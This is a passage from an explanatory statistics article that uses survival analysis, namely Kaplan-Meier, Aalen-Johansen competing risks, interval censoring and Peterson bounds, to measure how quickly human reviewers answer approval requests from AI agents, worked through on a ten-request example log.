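A Kaplan-Meier curve starts at 1, drops at each event and stays flat in between, so its meaning depends on which events are counted. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) counts a pull request being either merged or closed without merging, and treats open requests as censored. This corresponds to counting both approvals and refusals as answers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) plots the probability that a pull request remains unmerged, which corresponds to counting only approvals. A team that refused requests promptly could appear fast on the first kind of curve and slow on the second.

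The next thing to check is how many requests each part of the curve rests on. In the example, the flat stretch from minute 20 to minute 60 might seem to show that reviewers never answer a request once it is 20 minutes old. A table under the curve would prevent that mistake:

| Just after minute | Still at risk | Answered so far | Censored so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
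| 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 45 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Only four requests could have received a late answer, and two of those dropped out before minute 60. Zabor and colleagues suggest ending a plot once fewer than about five cases remain at risk. By that rule, the curve for this log should stop at minute 20, and nobody should publish the 60-minute figure.

Readers seem to want this information. Morris, Jarvis and colleagues (2019), in *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research*, showed several designs to 1,274 people, mostly statisticians and clinicians, and 83% found a table like the one above more useful than the standard version, which gives only the numbers at risk. Confidence intervals were the favourite way to show uncertainty. When the researchers examined 50 trials published in four leading medical journals in 2013, 47 of the plots gave the numbers at risk but only five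 showed confidence intervals. (The respondents chose to take part, so the survey may overstate how much ordinary readers care.)

### The average wait within a limit

Managers often want a single number in minutes. The mean of a waiting time equals the area under its survival curve, but the full area is unknown if the curve stops before it reaches zero. Kaplan and Meier credit Irwin with the solution, which is to choose a limit $L$ and calculate the mean up to that point. Statisticians now call this the *restricted mean*:

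$$\mu(L) = \int_0^L S(t)\,dt$$

It is the average of each request's wait or $L$, whichever is smaller. For a staircase, the area is a sum of rectangles. With a limit of 60 minutes the log gives

$$(2 \times 1) + (2 \times 0.9) + (6 \times 0.8) + (10 \times 0.686) + (40 \times 0.549) = 37.4$$

A request spends an estimated 37.4 minutes of its first hour without an answer, about four times the 9 minutes the dashboard would show. The standard error is 8.6 minutes by Kaplan and Meier's variance formula, or 9.9 with a correction they suggest for small numbers of events.

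The restricted mean has to be reported with its limit, because the same log gives a mean of 20.9 minutes when the limit is 30 minutes. Kaplan and Meier also advise reporting the share that survives past the limit. Here that share is 0.549, so more than half of the requests count as a full 60 minutes in the average, however long they eventually wait.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) applies the restricted mean to code written by AI agents, with limits of 90 and 150 days. The restricted mean at 90 days is the average number of days a line of code stays unmodified during its first 90 days.

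A restricted mean is harder to improve by accident than an ordinary average. In the earlier example, shortening the timer from 60 minutes to 12 lowered the average response time. The restricted mean up to 12 minutes stayed at about 10 minutes, because the Kaplan-Meier curve for the first 12 minutes is the same under both timers.

The average response time among answered requests is still useful if it is reported with the share answered. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents on a social network, reports separately whether comments get replies and how quickly those replies come. The distinction also matters for oversight, because a team that answers only four in ten requests, but within minutes, has a different problem from one that answers every request slowly. Both numbers, however, depend on how long the analyst waited before extracting the records.

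### How long was the follow-up?

An analyst who extracts the records too soon after the requests arrive will see few long waits, so readers can reasonably ask how long observation lasted. Medical papers often give a median follow-up time. *Quantification of follow-up time in oncology clinical trials* (Rufibach, Grinsted and colleagues, 2022) lists seven quantities that researchers have used to measure follow-up time. It cites a review that found no definition of the term in 34 of 60 trials.

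The *reverse Kaplan-Meier* method swaps the roles of event and censoring. The end of observation becomes the event, and an answer becomes the thing that prevents anyone from seeing it. In the log, observation ends without an answer at minutes 6, 15, 25, 40 and 60, when 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 requests respectively are at risk. The reversed curve falls to

$$\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{4} = 0.547$$

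after minute 25 and to 0.365 after minute 40, so the median follow-up is 40 minutes. The median of all ten recorded waits is only 17.5 minutes, because a prompt answer makes for a short wait even if the analyst would have watched for much longer. Using the six censored requests alone gives 32.5 minutes. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* prefers the reverse method because it draws on every case.

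The 40 minutes describes how long requests remained available for an answer, for any reason, because the data cut ended observation of only E and H, while users or timers ended it for the other four. To find how long the analyst could have watched each request, you would need its start time and the time of the data cut. *New methods for estimating follow-up rates in cohort studies* also points out that early events shrink the later at-risk sets, which can make follow-up look worse. A team that answers more requests early could therefore appear to have poorer follow-up than a slower team with the same data cut.

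Rufibach and colleagues argue that median follow-up time rarely answers the question people have. If the question is how much the curve could still change, they point to Betensky's proposal to recalculate it under the most extreme outcomes for the cases still open. Suppose reviewers answer E and H immediately after the data cut. The unanswered share at 60 minutes falls from 0.549 to 0.305, and the median response time becomes 20 minutes. If both requests instead stay unanswered for the full hour, the share rises only to 0.571. The current estimate could therefore fall much further than it could rise, which a median follow-up of 40 minutes would not show.

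### When the log has only rough times

The calculations so far assume that the log records the exact minute of each answer, but often it doesn't. In the Auth0 flow described earlier, the agent's server repeatedly checks whether a decision has arrived. If the log contains only the times of those checks, an answer that first shows up at minute 30 could have come at any time since the previous check. Statisticians call it *interval censoring* when an event is known to have happened between two times but its exact time is unknown.

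Logs that keep only dates give less precise waiting times. A request dated Monday with an answer dated Tuesday may have waited a few minutes across midnight or almost 48 hours.

Using the time of a check as the time of the event makes the event seem to have taken longer than it did. *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach* measured this effect in simulated experiments on worm lifespan. Recording each death at the next inspection raised the mean and median lifespan by about half the gap between inspections, or 0.5 days for daily checks and 1.5 days for checks every three days. If the system in the example checked for answers every 15 minutes after each request, it would record A, B and D at minute 15 and F at minute 30. Their mean would be 18.75 minutes, more than twice the true mean of 9.

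Placing each answer at the midpoint of its interval gives 11.25 minutes, which is closer. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* (2026) defends this kind of substitution because it lets analysts use ordinary survival software and explicit formulas for standard errors. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that midpoints can bias the early part of the curve and make estimates look more precise than they are, because the software treats guessed times as exact.

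Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, found a way to estimate the curve without guessing. Response times with periodic inspections were one of his examples. The method can be worked by hand on the log if withdrawals and expiries have exact times but answers come only from the 15-minute checks:

- A, B and D got an answer between 0 and 15 minutes, and F between 15 and 30.
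- C had no answer by minute 6, E by minute 15, G by minute 25, H by minute 30, and I and J by minute 60.

H counts only up to minute 30 because that was the last check, even though the data cut came at minute 40. Counting it up to minute 40 would be equivalent to an error that Zabor and colleagues describe in cancer research, where analysts treat a patient who was alive on a certain date as free of recurrence on that date, although nobody had done a scan.

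Turnbull showed that the most likely curve can fall only within certain intervals. Each starts at the lower limit for some request and ends at an upper limit, with no other limit in between. Here the intervals are 6 to 15 minutes, 25 to 30 minutes, and anything over 60. To find their probabilities, the method starts with a guess, such as one-third each. It then divides each request among the intervals that are possible for it, in proportion to the current probabilities. A, B and D belong wholly to the first interval, F to the second, and H, I and J to the third. C could belong to any of them, so each gets a third of it. E and G are split equally between the second and third.

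The totals are 3.33, 2.33 and 4.33 requests. Dividing by ten gives new probabilities of 0.333, 0.233 and 0.433, and the method repeats the sharing with these probabilities. They settle at 0.333, 0.167 and 0.5, where another round changes nothing. Turnbull calls this property self-consistency.

Based on the checks, the estimated share still unanswered is 67% after 15 minutes and 50% after 30, compared with 69% and 55% from the exact times. The estimates differ because the checks don't show whether F's answer came before or after G's withdrawal, or which of the early answers came before C's withdrawal. The most likely curve places all these answers after the withdrawals. It also doesn't determine how the probability is spread within each interval, so a median based on rough times may only be a range.

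Turnbull's method is still in use and under development. Loots and Coolen (2026), in *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*, construct upper and lower bounds for a future observation, and his estimate lies between them. They state the standard assumption that inspection times are independent of the events. Checking the queue every 15 minutes meets this assumption, but checking it only when a reviewer logs in does not, because logging in makes an answer more likely.

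When a log contains only rough times, Zabor and colleagues recommend keeping the earliest and latest possible time for each event. If the documentation doesn't mention polling, large, regularly spaced drops in the curve are a sign of it.

### The independence assumption

The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that censoring is independent of how long an answer would have taken. In practice, this means that people who leave a study at a given point should be as likely to have the event later as those who remain (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*).

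For E and H this is usually reasonable, because the analyst chose the data cut without regard to those two requests. It can fail if conditions have changed. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique introduced five years before the analysis, which affects only patients followed for less than five years. If a company halved its review team this morning, the requests still open at noon will probably wait longer than requests did last week. Grouping requests by start date can reveal this kind of change.

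The assumption is harder to defend for withdrawn requests. The estimator passed C's weight to the seven requests still waiting, as if C had the same prospects as they did. But a request that a user withdraws after hearing nothing may be one that reviewers were avoiding. In that case the curve falls too fast and the reviewers look better than they should. Overslash's automatic withdrawals seem less troubling, although they affect agents that ask often, which may also ask harder questions.

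An analyst cannot tell from the log alone whether censoring is independent. Kaplan and Meier point out that if the records contain only the time and type of each ending, a model with independent censoring can always reproduce them, and so can many models without it. Extra information, such as the reason for each withdrawal or the type of action the agent proposed, lets the analyst make separate estimates for groups in which independence is more plausible.

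Even if the assumption holds, 0.549 describes a hypothetical case in which nobody withdraws a request during the first hour. A company that wants to know how its requests actually end has to treat withdrawal as a competing event instead.

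## How should expiries and withdrawals be counted beside answers?

A company may want to know what share of its requests reviewers answer, what share expire and what share someone withdraws. An analyst with Kaplan-Meier software could run it three times, each time counting one ending as the event and treating every other row as censored. On the ten-request log, the curve for answers leaves 0.549 of requests unanswered at 60 minutes, so the share answered comes out at 45.1%. Withdrawals came at minute 6, with eight requests at risk, and at minute 25, with four at risk:

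$$1 - \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{3}{4} = 0.344$$

Both of the requests that reached minute 60 expired, so for expiries the calculation is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{2}\right) = 1$$

The three results, 45.1% answered, 34.4% withdrawn and 100% expired, are all too high. They total 179.5%, but a request can end in only one way, so the true shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

The 100% expiry figure is the strangest of them. When every request has the same timer, all those still waiting at the deadline expire at once, so the last factor in the product is zero. A team that answered 999 requests and let one expire would also get 100%.

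The shares are too high because each calculation redistributes the weight of requests that ended in some other way. C's weight goes to the requests still waiting, as if C could still get an answer.

*Accounting for competing risks in randomized controlled trials* (Austin and Fine, 2017) points out that the Kaplan-Meier share is too high even if the competing events are independent of each other. So even if withdrawals had nothing to do with how long an answer would have taken, 45.1% would still be too high for the share of requests that get one.

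### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

For a reviewer to answer a request at minute 20, the request must still be waiting just before minute 20, and the reviewer must then answer it. The probability is the product of the two steps:

$$P(\text{answered at } t_j) = P(\text{waiting just before } t_j) \times P(\text{answered at } t_j \mid \text{waiting just before } t_j)$$

A request is still waiting only if it has not been closed for any reason, including withdrawal. The first factor therefore comes from a Kaplan-Meier curve, $\hat S(t)$, that counts any closure as an event.

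Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ be the times at which requests closed, let $n_j$ be the number of requests at risk just before $t_j$, and let $d_{kj}$ be the number that ended in way $k$ at $t_j$. We estimate the second factor by $d_{kj}/n_j$, the fraction of waiting requests that ended in way $k$ at $t_j$. Statisticians call the underlying rate the *cause-specific hazard*, because the "causes" were originally causes of death.

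Adding up the products gives the cumulative incidence:

$$\hat F_k(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S(t_{j-1}) \, \frac{d_{kj}}{n_j}$$

with $\hat S(t_0) = 1$. This is the *Aalen-Johansen estimator*, named after the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen, whose work on it appeared in 1978. The log needs seven steps:

| Minute | Ending | At risk | Waiting just before | Fraction that ends | Amount added |
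|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | Answered | 10 | 1.00 | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Answered | 9 | 0.90 | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Withdrawn | 8 | 0.80 | 1/8 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Answered | 7 | 0.70 | 1/7 | 0.10 |
| 20 | Answered | 5 | 0.60 | 1/5 | 0.12 |
| 25 | Withdrawn | 4 | 0.48 | 1/4 | 0.12 |
| 60 | Expired | 2 | 0.36 | 2/2 | 0.36 |

The answers add up to 0.42, the withdrawals to 0.22 and the expiries to 0.36, for a total of 1. The amount added at each step equals the fall in the share still waiting, so the three endings and the share still waiting always add up to 1.

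C now keeps its starting weight of 0.1 as a withdrawal, and only the weights of E and H are redistributed. When observation of E stops at minute 15, its 0.1 is split equally among F, G, H, I and J. This raises H's weight to 0.12, which goes to I and J when observation of H stops at minute 40. Together, these redistributions add 2 percentage points to answers, 2 to withdrawals and 16 to expiries.

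The running totals show how the log's requests end over the hour:

| Just after minute | Answered | Withdrawn | Expired | Still waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 42% | 10% | 0% | 48% |
| 25 | 42% | 22% | 0% | 36% |
| 60 | 42% | 22% | 36% | 0% |

Every row adds up to 100%, so an analyst can draw the table as a stacked area chart in which the share still waiting shrinks to zero. This single chart shows how many requests were answered and what happened to the rest.

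The expiry share of 36% is higher than the earlier dashboard rates of 20%, 25% and 33%, which vary with the denominator. The difference comes mostly from request H, which had waited 40 minutes without an answer. Both of the other requests that lasted that long later expired, so the estimator counts H entirely towards expiry. Two requests are weak evidence for that, and the true expiry share for these ten requests could be 20%, 30% or 40%.

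The 42% is also a very uncertain estimate of how often the team answers. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 74%.

The estimator still assumes independent censoring, but only for E and H, which the data cut censored. It does not need the earlier calculation's doubtful assumption about how long reviewers would have taken over C and G.

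*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019), the plan for a large study of side effects in drug trials, compares how different methods handle censoring and competing events. Aalen-Johansen accounts for both, while a simple percentage of all cases accounts only for competing events and one minus Kaplan-Meier accounts only for censoring.

If nothing is censored, the Aalen-Johansen estimator gives the same answer as simple counting. A company with a 60-minute timer could therefore wait an hour after the last request and divide the count of each outcome by the total number of requests. The estimator is worth using when timers last for days, when requests can wait indefinitely, or when someone needs the figures now.

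### How long until a request ends?

The area under the curve for requests still waiting gives the mean time until a request ends in any way, up to a limit. With a limit of 60 minutes it is

$$(2 \times 1) + (2 \times 0.9) + (2 \times 0.8) + (4 \times 0.7) + (10 \times 0.6) + (5 \times 0.48) + (35 \times 0.36) = 29.2$$

The earlier restricted mean of 37.4 minutes estimated how long requests would go without an answer if nobody withdrew any, whereas requests actually stay in the queue for 29.2 minutes on average. The shorter time is useful for working out how many requests will be waiting at once, but it doesn't measure how good the service is. If agents cancelled every request after a minute, the mean time in the queue would be about one minute, but reviewers would have decided almost nothing.

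Shortening the timer has a similar effect. With the 12-minute timer from the earlier example, reviewers answer 30% of requests, users or the system withdraw 10%, and 60% expire. The mean time until a request ends drops to 9.4 minutes, even though the reviewers did nothing differently. Cumulative incidence describes what happens to requests under the company's current rules, so a change in the answered share may come from the timer, the agents or the users as well as from the reviewers.

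### When the two methods agree

One minus Kaplan-Meier can also be written as a sum:

$$1 - \hat S_{\text{KM},k}(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S_{\text{KM},k}(t_{j-1}) \, \frac{d_{kj}}{n_j}$$

Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen use the same fractions $d_{kj}/n_j$ but multiply them by different shares. Aalen-Johansen uses the share of requests that have avoided every ending. Kaplan-Meier uses the share that would have avoided ending $k$ if no other ending existed, which is the same or larger.

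Both methods use the same multipliers for A and B because nobody had withdrawn a request by then. For D, Kaplan-Meier uses 0.8 instead of 0.7, and dividing that difference by the seven requests at risk adds 1.4 percentage points. For F, it uses 0.686 instead of 0.6, which adds another 1.7 points. These two additions account for the gap between 45.1% and 42%.

The error therefore depends on the order of events. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, proves that Kaplan-Meier gives the right share for an ending if and only if every competing event comes after the last case of that ending. A log with one fixed timer and no withdrawals meets this condition for answers, since all the expiries come at the deadline. Without C and G, both methods estimate that reviewers answer 53.1% of the remaining requests within the hour.

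Even then, Kaplan-Meier still gives 100% for expiries, while Aalen-Johansen gives 46.9%. Espuny-Pujol shows that when at least two kinds of ending occur, the separate Kaplan-Meier shares always add up to more than the true total, so if the figure for one ending is correct, the whole excess falls on the others.

The condition does not hold when timers have different lengths. Espuny-Pujol gives an example, adapted from Pepe and Mori, in which 30 of 100 patients relapse and 40 die without relapsing. If the relapses all come first, Kaplan-Meier gives the correct 30%. If the deaths all come first, only 60 patients remain when the relapses begin, and Kaplan-Meier gives 50%.

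The same error could occur with 100 requests if 40 had a five-minute timer and expired, and reviewers then answered 30 of the 60 with longer timers. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the answered share would be 50%, although only 30% of the requests were answered. Ascend's default timers are shorter for riskier requests, so putting all the requests on one curve could cause this error.

An outsider who has only the published curves can still calculate the total error. With $K$ kinds of ending, Espuny-Pujol shows that the excess is

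$$\hat S(t) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat S_{\text{KM},k}(t) + (K - 1)$$

For the log at 60 minutes, this gives $0 - (0.549 + 0.656 + 0) + 2 = 0.795$, which matches the 79.5 percentage points by which the three shares exceeded 100%. The error in any one share cannot exceed this total, so when the total is small, the choice of method hardly matters.

A large total is less informative about the error in each share. The paper suggests, based mainly on data with two kinds of ending, that the error for the ending of interest is typically about half the total. For this log that would be 40 points, but the answered share is only 3 points too high. The expiry share is 64 points too high because the timer closes all remaining cases at once. The rule seems a poor fit for queues with deadlines.

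Analysts can account for some competing events but miss others. Suppose they treat expiry as a competing event but withdrawal as censoring, perhaps because the dashboard has no category for withdrawals. They would then estimate that 45.1% of escalations are answered and 54.9% expire. Both estimates are too high, but the error is easy to miss because they add up to 100%. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2020) found the same problem in drug trials, where counting only death as a competing event, and ignoring the other events that end observation of side effects, overstated the risk of those effects.

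### Approvals and refusals

So far "answered" has covered both approvals and refusals, which may take very different amounts of time. If refusals take much longer, the median across all decisions could change just because the share of refusals had changed.

Separating the two requires knowing which requests a person actually refused. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to fix slow software in public projects. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes that had closed, and 61% of the rejections came with no stated reason. Without a reason, it can be hard to tell whether a maintainer turned a fix down or never dealt with it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) follows a common convention in pull request research of leaving out open pull requests and treating everything closed without a merge as rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*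 (2026) cites a study that annotated rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning them, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. An abandoned pull request is closer to an expired escalation, and a duplicate is closer to a withdrawn one. Applied to the ten-request log, the same convention would add C, G, I and J as refusals, although no reviewer refused them.

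Software can also create false refusals, as some of the sample programs described earlier do. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the choices developers make in a harness, the program that turns a model's replies into actions. It lists refused actions separately from those that someone stopped and those that never started. A log that recorded all three as refusals would count refusals that nobody made.

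To see how the split affects the estimates, suppose reviewers approved A, B and D and refused F. Each method can then treat approval and refusal as separate endings:

| | Aalen-Johansen | One minus Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved | 30% | 31.4% |
| Refused | 12% | 20% |
| Sum of the two | 42% | 51.4% |
| Answered, as one ending | 42% | 45.1% |

With Aalen-Johansen, the shares for approval and refusal add up to the share answered, whereas with Kaplan-Meier the total depends on how finely the analyst divides the endings. The error is worst for the refusal because it came after approvals and a withdrawal had closed four requests. Once answers are split, a single fixed timer no longer prevents the error, even if nobody withdraws a request. An approval rules out a later refusal, so Kaplan-Meier will overstate refusals if any approvals come before them.

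Sorting answers into approvals and refusals may not be enough. Some products let a reviewer change an action before approving it, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes, and an analyst could count these edited approvals separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives a reason to do so, since it lists the time taken to approve, the share of actions that reviewers edit and the share they reject among the evidence that approval is a real check. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy implies. A high share of answered escalations would not show whether reviewers are really checking, but the split between approvals, edits and refusals might.

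### The same error in medical research

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades but still often get it wrong. Austin and Fine examined 40 trials with waiting times as their main outcome, published in four leading medical journals in the last three months of 2015. In 31 of them, a death could have prevented the outcome being studied. Twenty-four of those 31 reported a Kaplan-Meier analysis, and only five used cumulative incidence.

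The habit has persisted in at least one specialty. *The importance of considering competing risks in recurrence analysis of intracranial meningioma* looked at 169 studies, published from 2020 to early 2023, of whether a type of brain tumour returns after treatment. Of these, 159 used Kaplan-Meier and ten used Aalen-Johansen.

These counts show how many studies were open to the error but not how far it changed their results. *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018) combined 55 studies that allowed both the Kaplan-Meier estimate and the cumulative incidence to be calculated. On average, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 1.41 times the cumulative incidence, and 2.36 times in studies where competing events were frequent. Researchers are more likely to calculate both when they suspect a difference, so the average for all medical studies may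 be lower.

The closest medical parallel to a queue of escalations is a transplant waiting list. Espuny-Pujol reanalysed the records of 815 people waiting for a liver, most of whom left the list because they received one. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the risk of dying while waiting was 16.1%, about twice the cumulative incidence of 8.1%. Kaplan-Meier could exaggerate the expiry rate in the same way in a queue where reviewers answer most requests, because it treats answered requests as if they could still expire.

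The liver records were one of six sets of patient data in that paper, and the error ranged from 0.4 to 14.6 percentage points across the six. In two of the sets, competing events made up about 40% of all events, but the error was 7.7 points in one and 0.4 in the other. Espuny-Pujol concludes that the frequency of competing events isn't enough to predict the error, and emphasises the order in which events occur. But order can't explain this difference, because the paper's measure of order was also nearly the same in both sets (0.60). A more likely reason is that 58% of the patients in the first set had an event of any kind, compared with 11% in the second. When few cases have ended, one kind of ending has had little chance to prevent another. In a log with a timer, every request eventually ends, so the error can be much larger.

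The error can also distort comparisons. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) compared 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein with 468,740 similar people from the general population. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke caused by a blocked artery, or death from cardiovascular disease within ten years.

| | Patients with a clot | Comparison group | Difference |
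|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | 30.7% | 23.2% | 7.5 points |
| Aalen-Johansen | 23.5% | 20.2% | 3.3 points |

Both groups were very large, so chance explains almost none of the change. Kaplan-Meier inflated the risk more for the patients with a clot because more of them died of other causes (48% compared with 30%), and this more than doubled the difference between the groups. Two review teams could appear to differ for the same reason if users withdrew more requests from one team than from the other.

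## Can the records show how long people would have taken without a timer?

Reviewers answered an estimated 42% of the requests in the ten-request log within an hour. That figure describes a queue with a 60-minute timer, in which agents and users could withdraw requests. A manager who is thinking of lengthening the timer wants to know instead how long reviewers would have taken if every request had stayed in the queue until somebody answered it.

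*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) describes the same distinction for animals that can die of several causes. The "crude" probabilities describe what happens when all the causes operate together, and the "net" probabilities describe what would happen if only one cause existed. For the log, the Aalen-Johansen estimate of 42% is a crude probability. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 45.1% is an estimate of the net probability, and it is right only if withdrawals are unrelated to how long an answer would have taken.

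The timer expires no escalations in the log before minute 60, so until then only withdrawals hide possible answers. The log contains no waits beyond minute 60.

### Different worlds, identical logs

Someone withdrew request C after 6 minutes and request G after 25. The log would have the same ten rows whether reviewers would have answered each request a minute later or were avoiding both and would never have answered.

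A longer log of the same kind wouldn't help. Tsiatis assumed that the analyst knows the crude probabilities exactly, as if from an unlimited number of records, and proved that many different sets of net probabilities still fit them. One of those sets always has independent causes, and it is easy to construct. At each moment, divide the rate at which requests end in way $k$ by the share still waiting:

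$$r_k(t) = \frac{F_k'(t)}{S(t)}$$

A queue in which answers and withdrawals occurred independently at these rates would produce exactly the original records. Independent censoring can therefore account for any log, as Kaplan and Meier pointed out. Tsiatis noted that researchers often took a good fit as reassurance that censoring was independent, even though the fit was guaranteed.

The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, adapted here to answers and withdrawals, the probability that an answer would take longer than $t_1$ and a withdrawal longer than $t_2$ is

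$$P(T_1 > t_1,\, T_2 > t_2) = e^{-\lambda t_1 - \mu t_2 - \delta t_1 t_2}$$

Setting $t_2 = 0$ gives the true share of requests that would still be unanswered at time $t$ if nobody withdrew any, $e^{-\lambda t}$. An analyst who assumes independence gets $e^{-\lambda t - \delta t^2/2}$ instead. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the true share after 10 minutes is 37%, but the analyst gets 14%. Reviewers look much faster than they are because the requests that would have waited longest tend to be the ones that users or agents withdraw soonest.

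Tsiatis's proof allows waiting times to follow any distribution, so limiting the allowed distributions can yield a single answer. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which this works for two common families of models, if the analyst has data on how the cases differ. But the answer then depends on the chosen family being right.

### How a withdrawal can carry information

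Censoring is *informative* when a case's departure from the study is related to when its event would have happened. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who change hospitals because a treatment isn't working. They leave the study when they are most likely to stop the treatment.

Escalations can leave the queue unanswered for reasons related to how long a reviewer would have taken, and this can bias the Kaplan-Meier estimate in either direction. An agent may withdraw a request after finding another way to do the task. If that happens mostly with simple tasks, which a reviewer would have approved quickly, the estimate will make reviewers look slower than they are. Users may also close their sessions at the end of the day, as reviewers go home. Their requests would have waited overnight, so losing them makes reviewers look faster than they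 are.

Difficulty biases the curve when it affects both how soon reviewers answer requests and whether users withdraw them. If reviewers leave hard cases until last but users withdraw easy and hard requests at the same rate, the requests still waiting are representative of those withdrawn, so the reviewers' ordering alone doesn't bias the curve.

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how much this matters for a population of five equal-sized groups, where the event rate in the fastest group was five times that in the slowest. About two-thirds of cases were censored. When the true share without the event was 40%, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 48% if the groups with faster events were also censored faster, and 32% if they were censored more slowly. Across many such examples, they found substantial errors only when censoring was heavy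 and strongly related to the event.

The recorded reason for a withdrawal can be too general to help. Joshi recommends withdrawing all of an agent's open requests when it is stopped. A user might stop the agent because an unrelated meeting is starting or because the wait has been long. If the log records both as "stopped", the analyst can't separate harmless withdrawals from informative ones.

### The range that the records allow

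An analyst can avoid any assumption about the withdrawn requests by considering the two extremes. At one extreme, reviewers would never have answered them. At the other, reviewers would have answered each one immediately after its withdrawal. Until the timer runs out, the share that reviewers would have answered by time $t$ must therefore satisfy

$$F_{\text{answered}}(t) \;\le\; P(T_{\text{answer}} \le t) \;\le\; F_{\text{answered}}(t) + F_{\text{withdrawn}}(t)$$

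These are Peterson's bounds, published in 1976. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) describes them as sharp, so no method can narrow them using the observed data alone.

| Time since the request | Lowest possible share answered | Share if withdrawals are independent | Highest possible share answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
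| 5 minutes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 31.4% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 42% | 45.1% | 64% |
| Just over 60 minutes | 42% | Undefined | 100% |

Without a timer, between 42% and 64% of requests would have been answered within 30 minutes. The independence assumption gives a figure near the bottom of this range, but that doesn't make the bottom more likely. The figures in the table still depend on assuming that the data cut was unrelated to request E. Without that assumption, E could also have had an answer by minute 30, and the range would be 40% to 70%. Both ranges cover only what is unknown about these ten requests. They leave out sampling error, which is the uncertainty about how well ten requests represent the team's usual work.

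Before the timer runs out, the width of these bounds equals the share of requests withdrawn, which is 22 percentage points here. In a queue where users withdraw only 2% of requests, the width would be 2 points, and whether independence holds would hardly matter. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) calls such bounds "wide and uninformative" when nothing else restricts the answer, which is too pessimistic for queues with few withdrawals.

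Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, found a similar pattern when they compared models that predict waiting times. On three real datasets, they checked whether the ranking of the models held up without assuming independent censoring. The ranking held up only for records of early mortgage repayments, where there was little censoring.

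### How different would withdrawn requests have been?

Peterson's bounds allow for even implausible cases, such as reviewers answering every withdrawn request immediately. A *sensitivity analysis* varies the doubtful assumption over a plausible range and reports how the result changes. Slud and Rubinstein do this with one number, $\rho$, which is the rate at which withdrawn requests would have been answered divided by the rate among requests still waiting. If $\rho = 1$, the result is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. If $\rho = 2$, withdrawn requests would have been answered at twice the rate of those still waiting, and if $\rho = 0$, they would never have been answered.

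Take request C, which has a weight of 0.1. When D got its answer, seven requests were waiting, so the odds of an answer for any one of them were 1 to 6. When F got its answer, they were 1 to 4. Slud and Rubinstein's method multiplies these odds by $\rho$ for a withdrawn request. The estimated share answered by minute 30 is then

$$0.42 + 0.1 \left(1 - \frac{6}{6+\rho} \times \frac{4}{4+\rho}\right)$$

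This gives 43.8% for $\rho = 0.5$, 45.1% for $\rho = 1$ and 47.0% for $\rho = 2$. The range is less reassuring than it looks, because it is narrow partly as a result of reviewers answering nothing after minute 20. The estimated answer rate after G's withdrawal is therefore zero, whatever the value of $\rho$. Even a very large $\rho$ would raise the estimate only to 52%, although the upper bound is 64%.

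The method is more informative with more data. Slud and Rubinstein applied it to 167 men from a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes. They counted the 113 fatal heart attacks as events and the other 54 deaths as censoring. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share without a fatal heart attack after 51 months was 31%. Peterson's bounds ran from 17% to 43%, while values of $\rho$ between 0.5 and 2 gave 26% to 36%.

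The analyst cannot estimate $\rho$ from the records, and so has to defend a range of values. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the cases that left with those that stayed, using whatever is known to affect the outcome. A company can do better than a hospital, because it can leave a random sample of withdrawn requests in the queue and measure how long reviewers take to answer them. This works only if the reviewers don't know which requests are in the sample, and they would spend some of their time on decisions that no longer matter.

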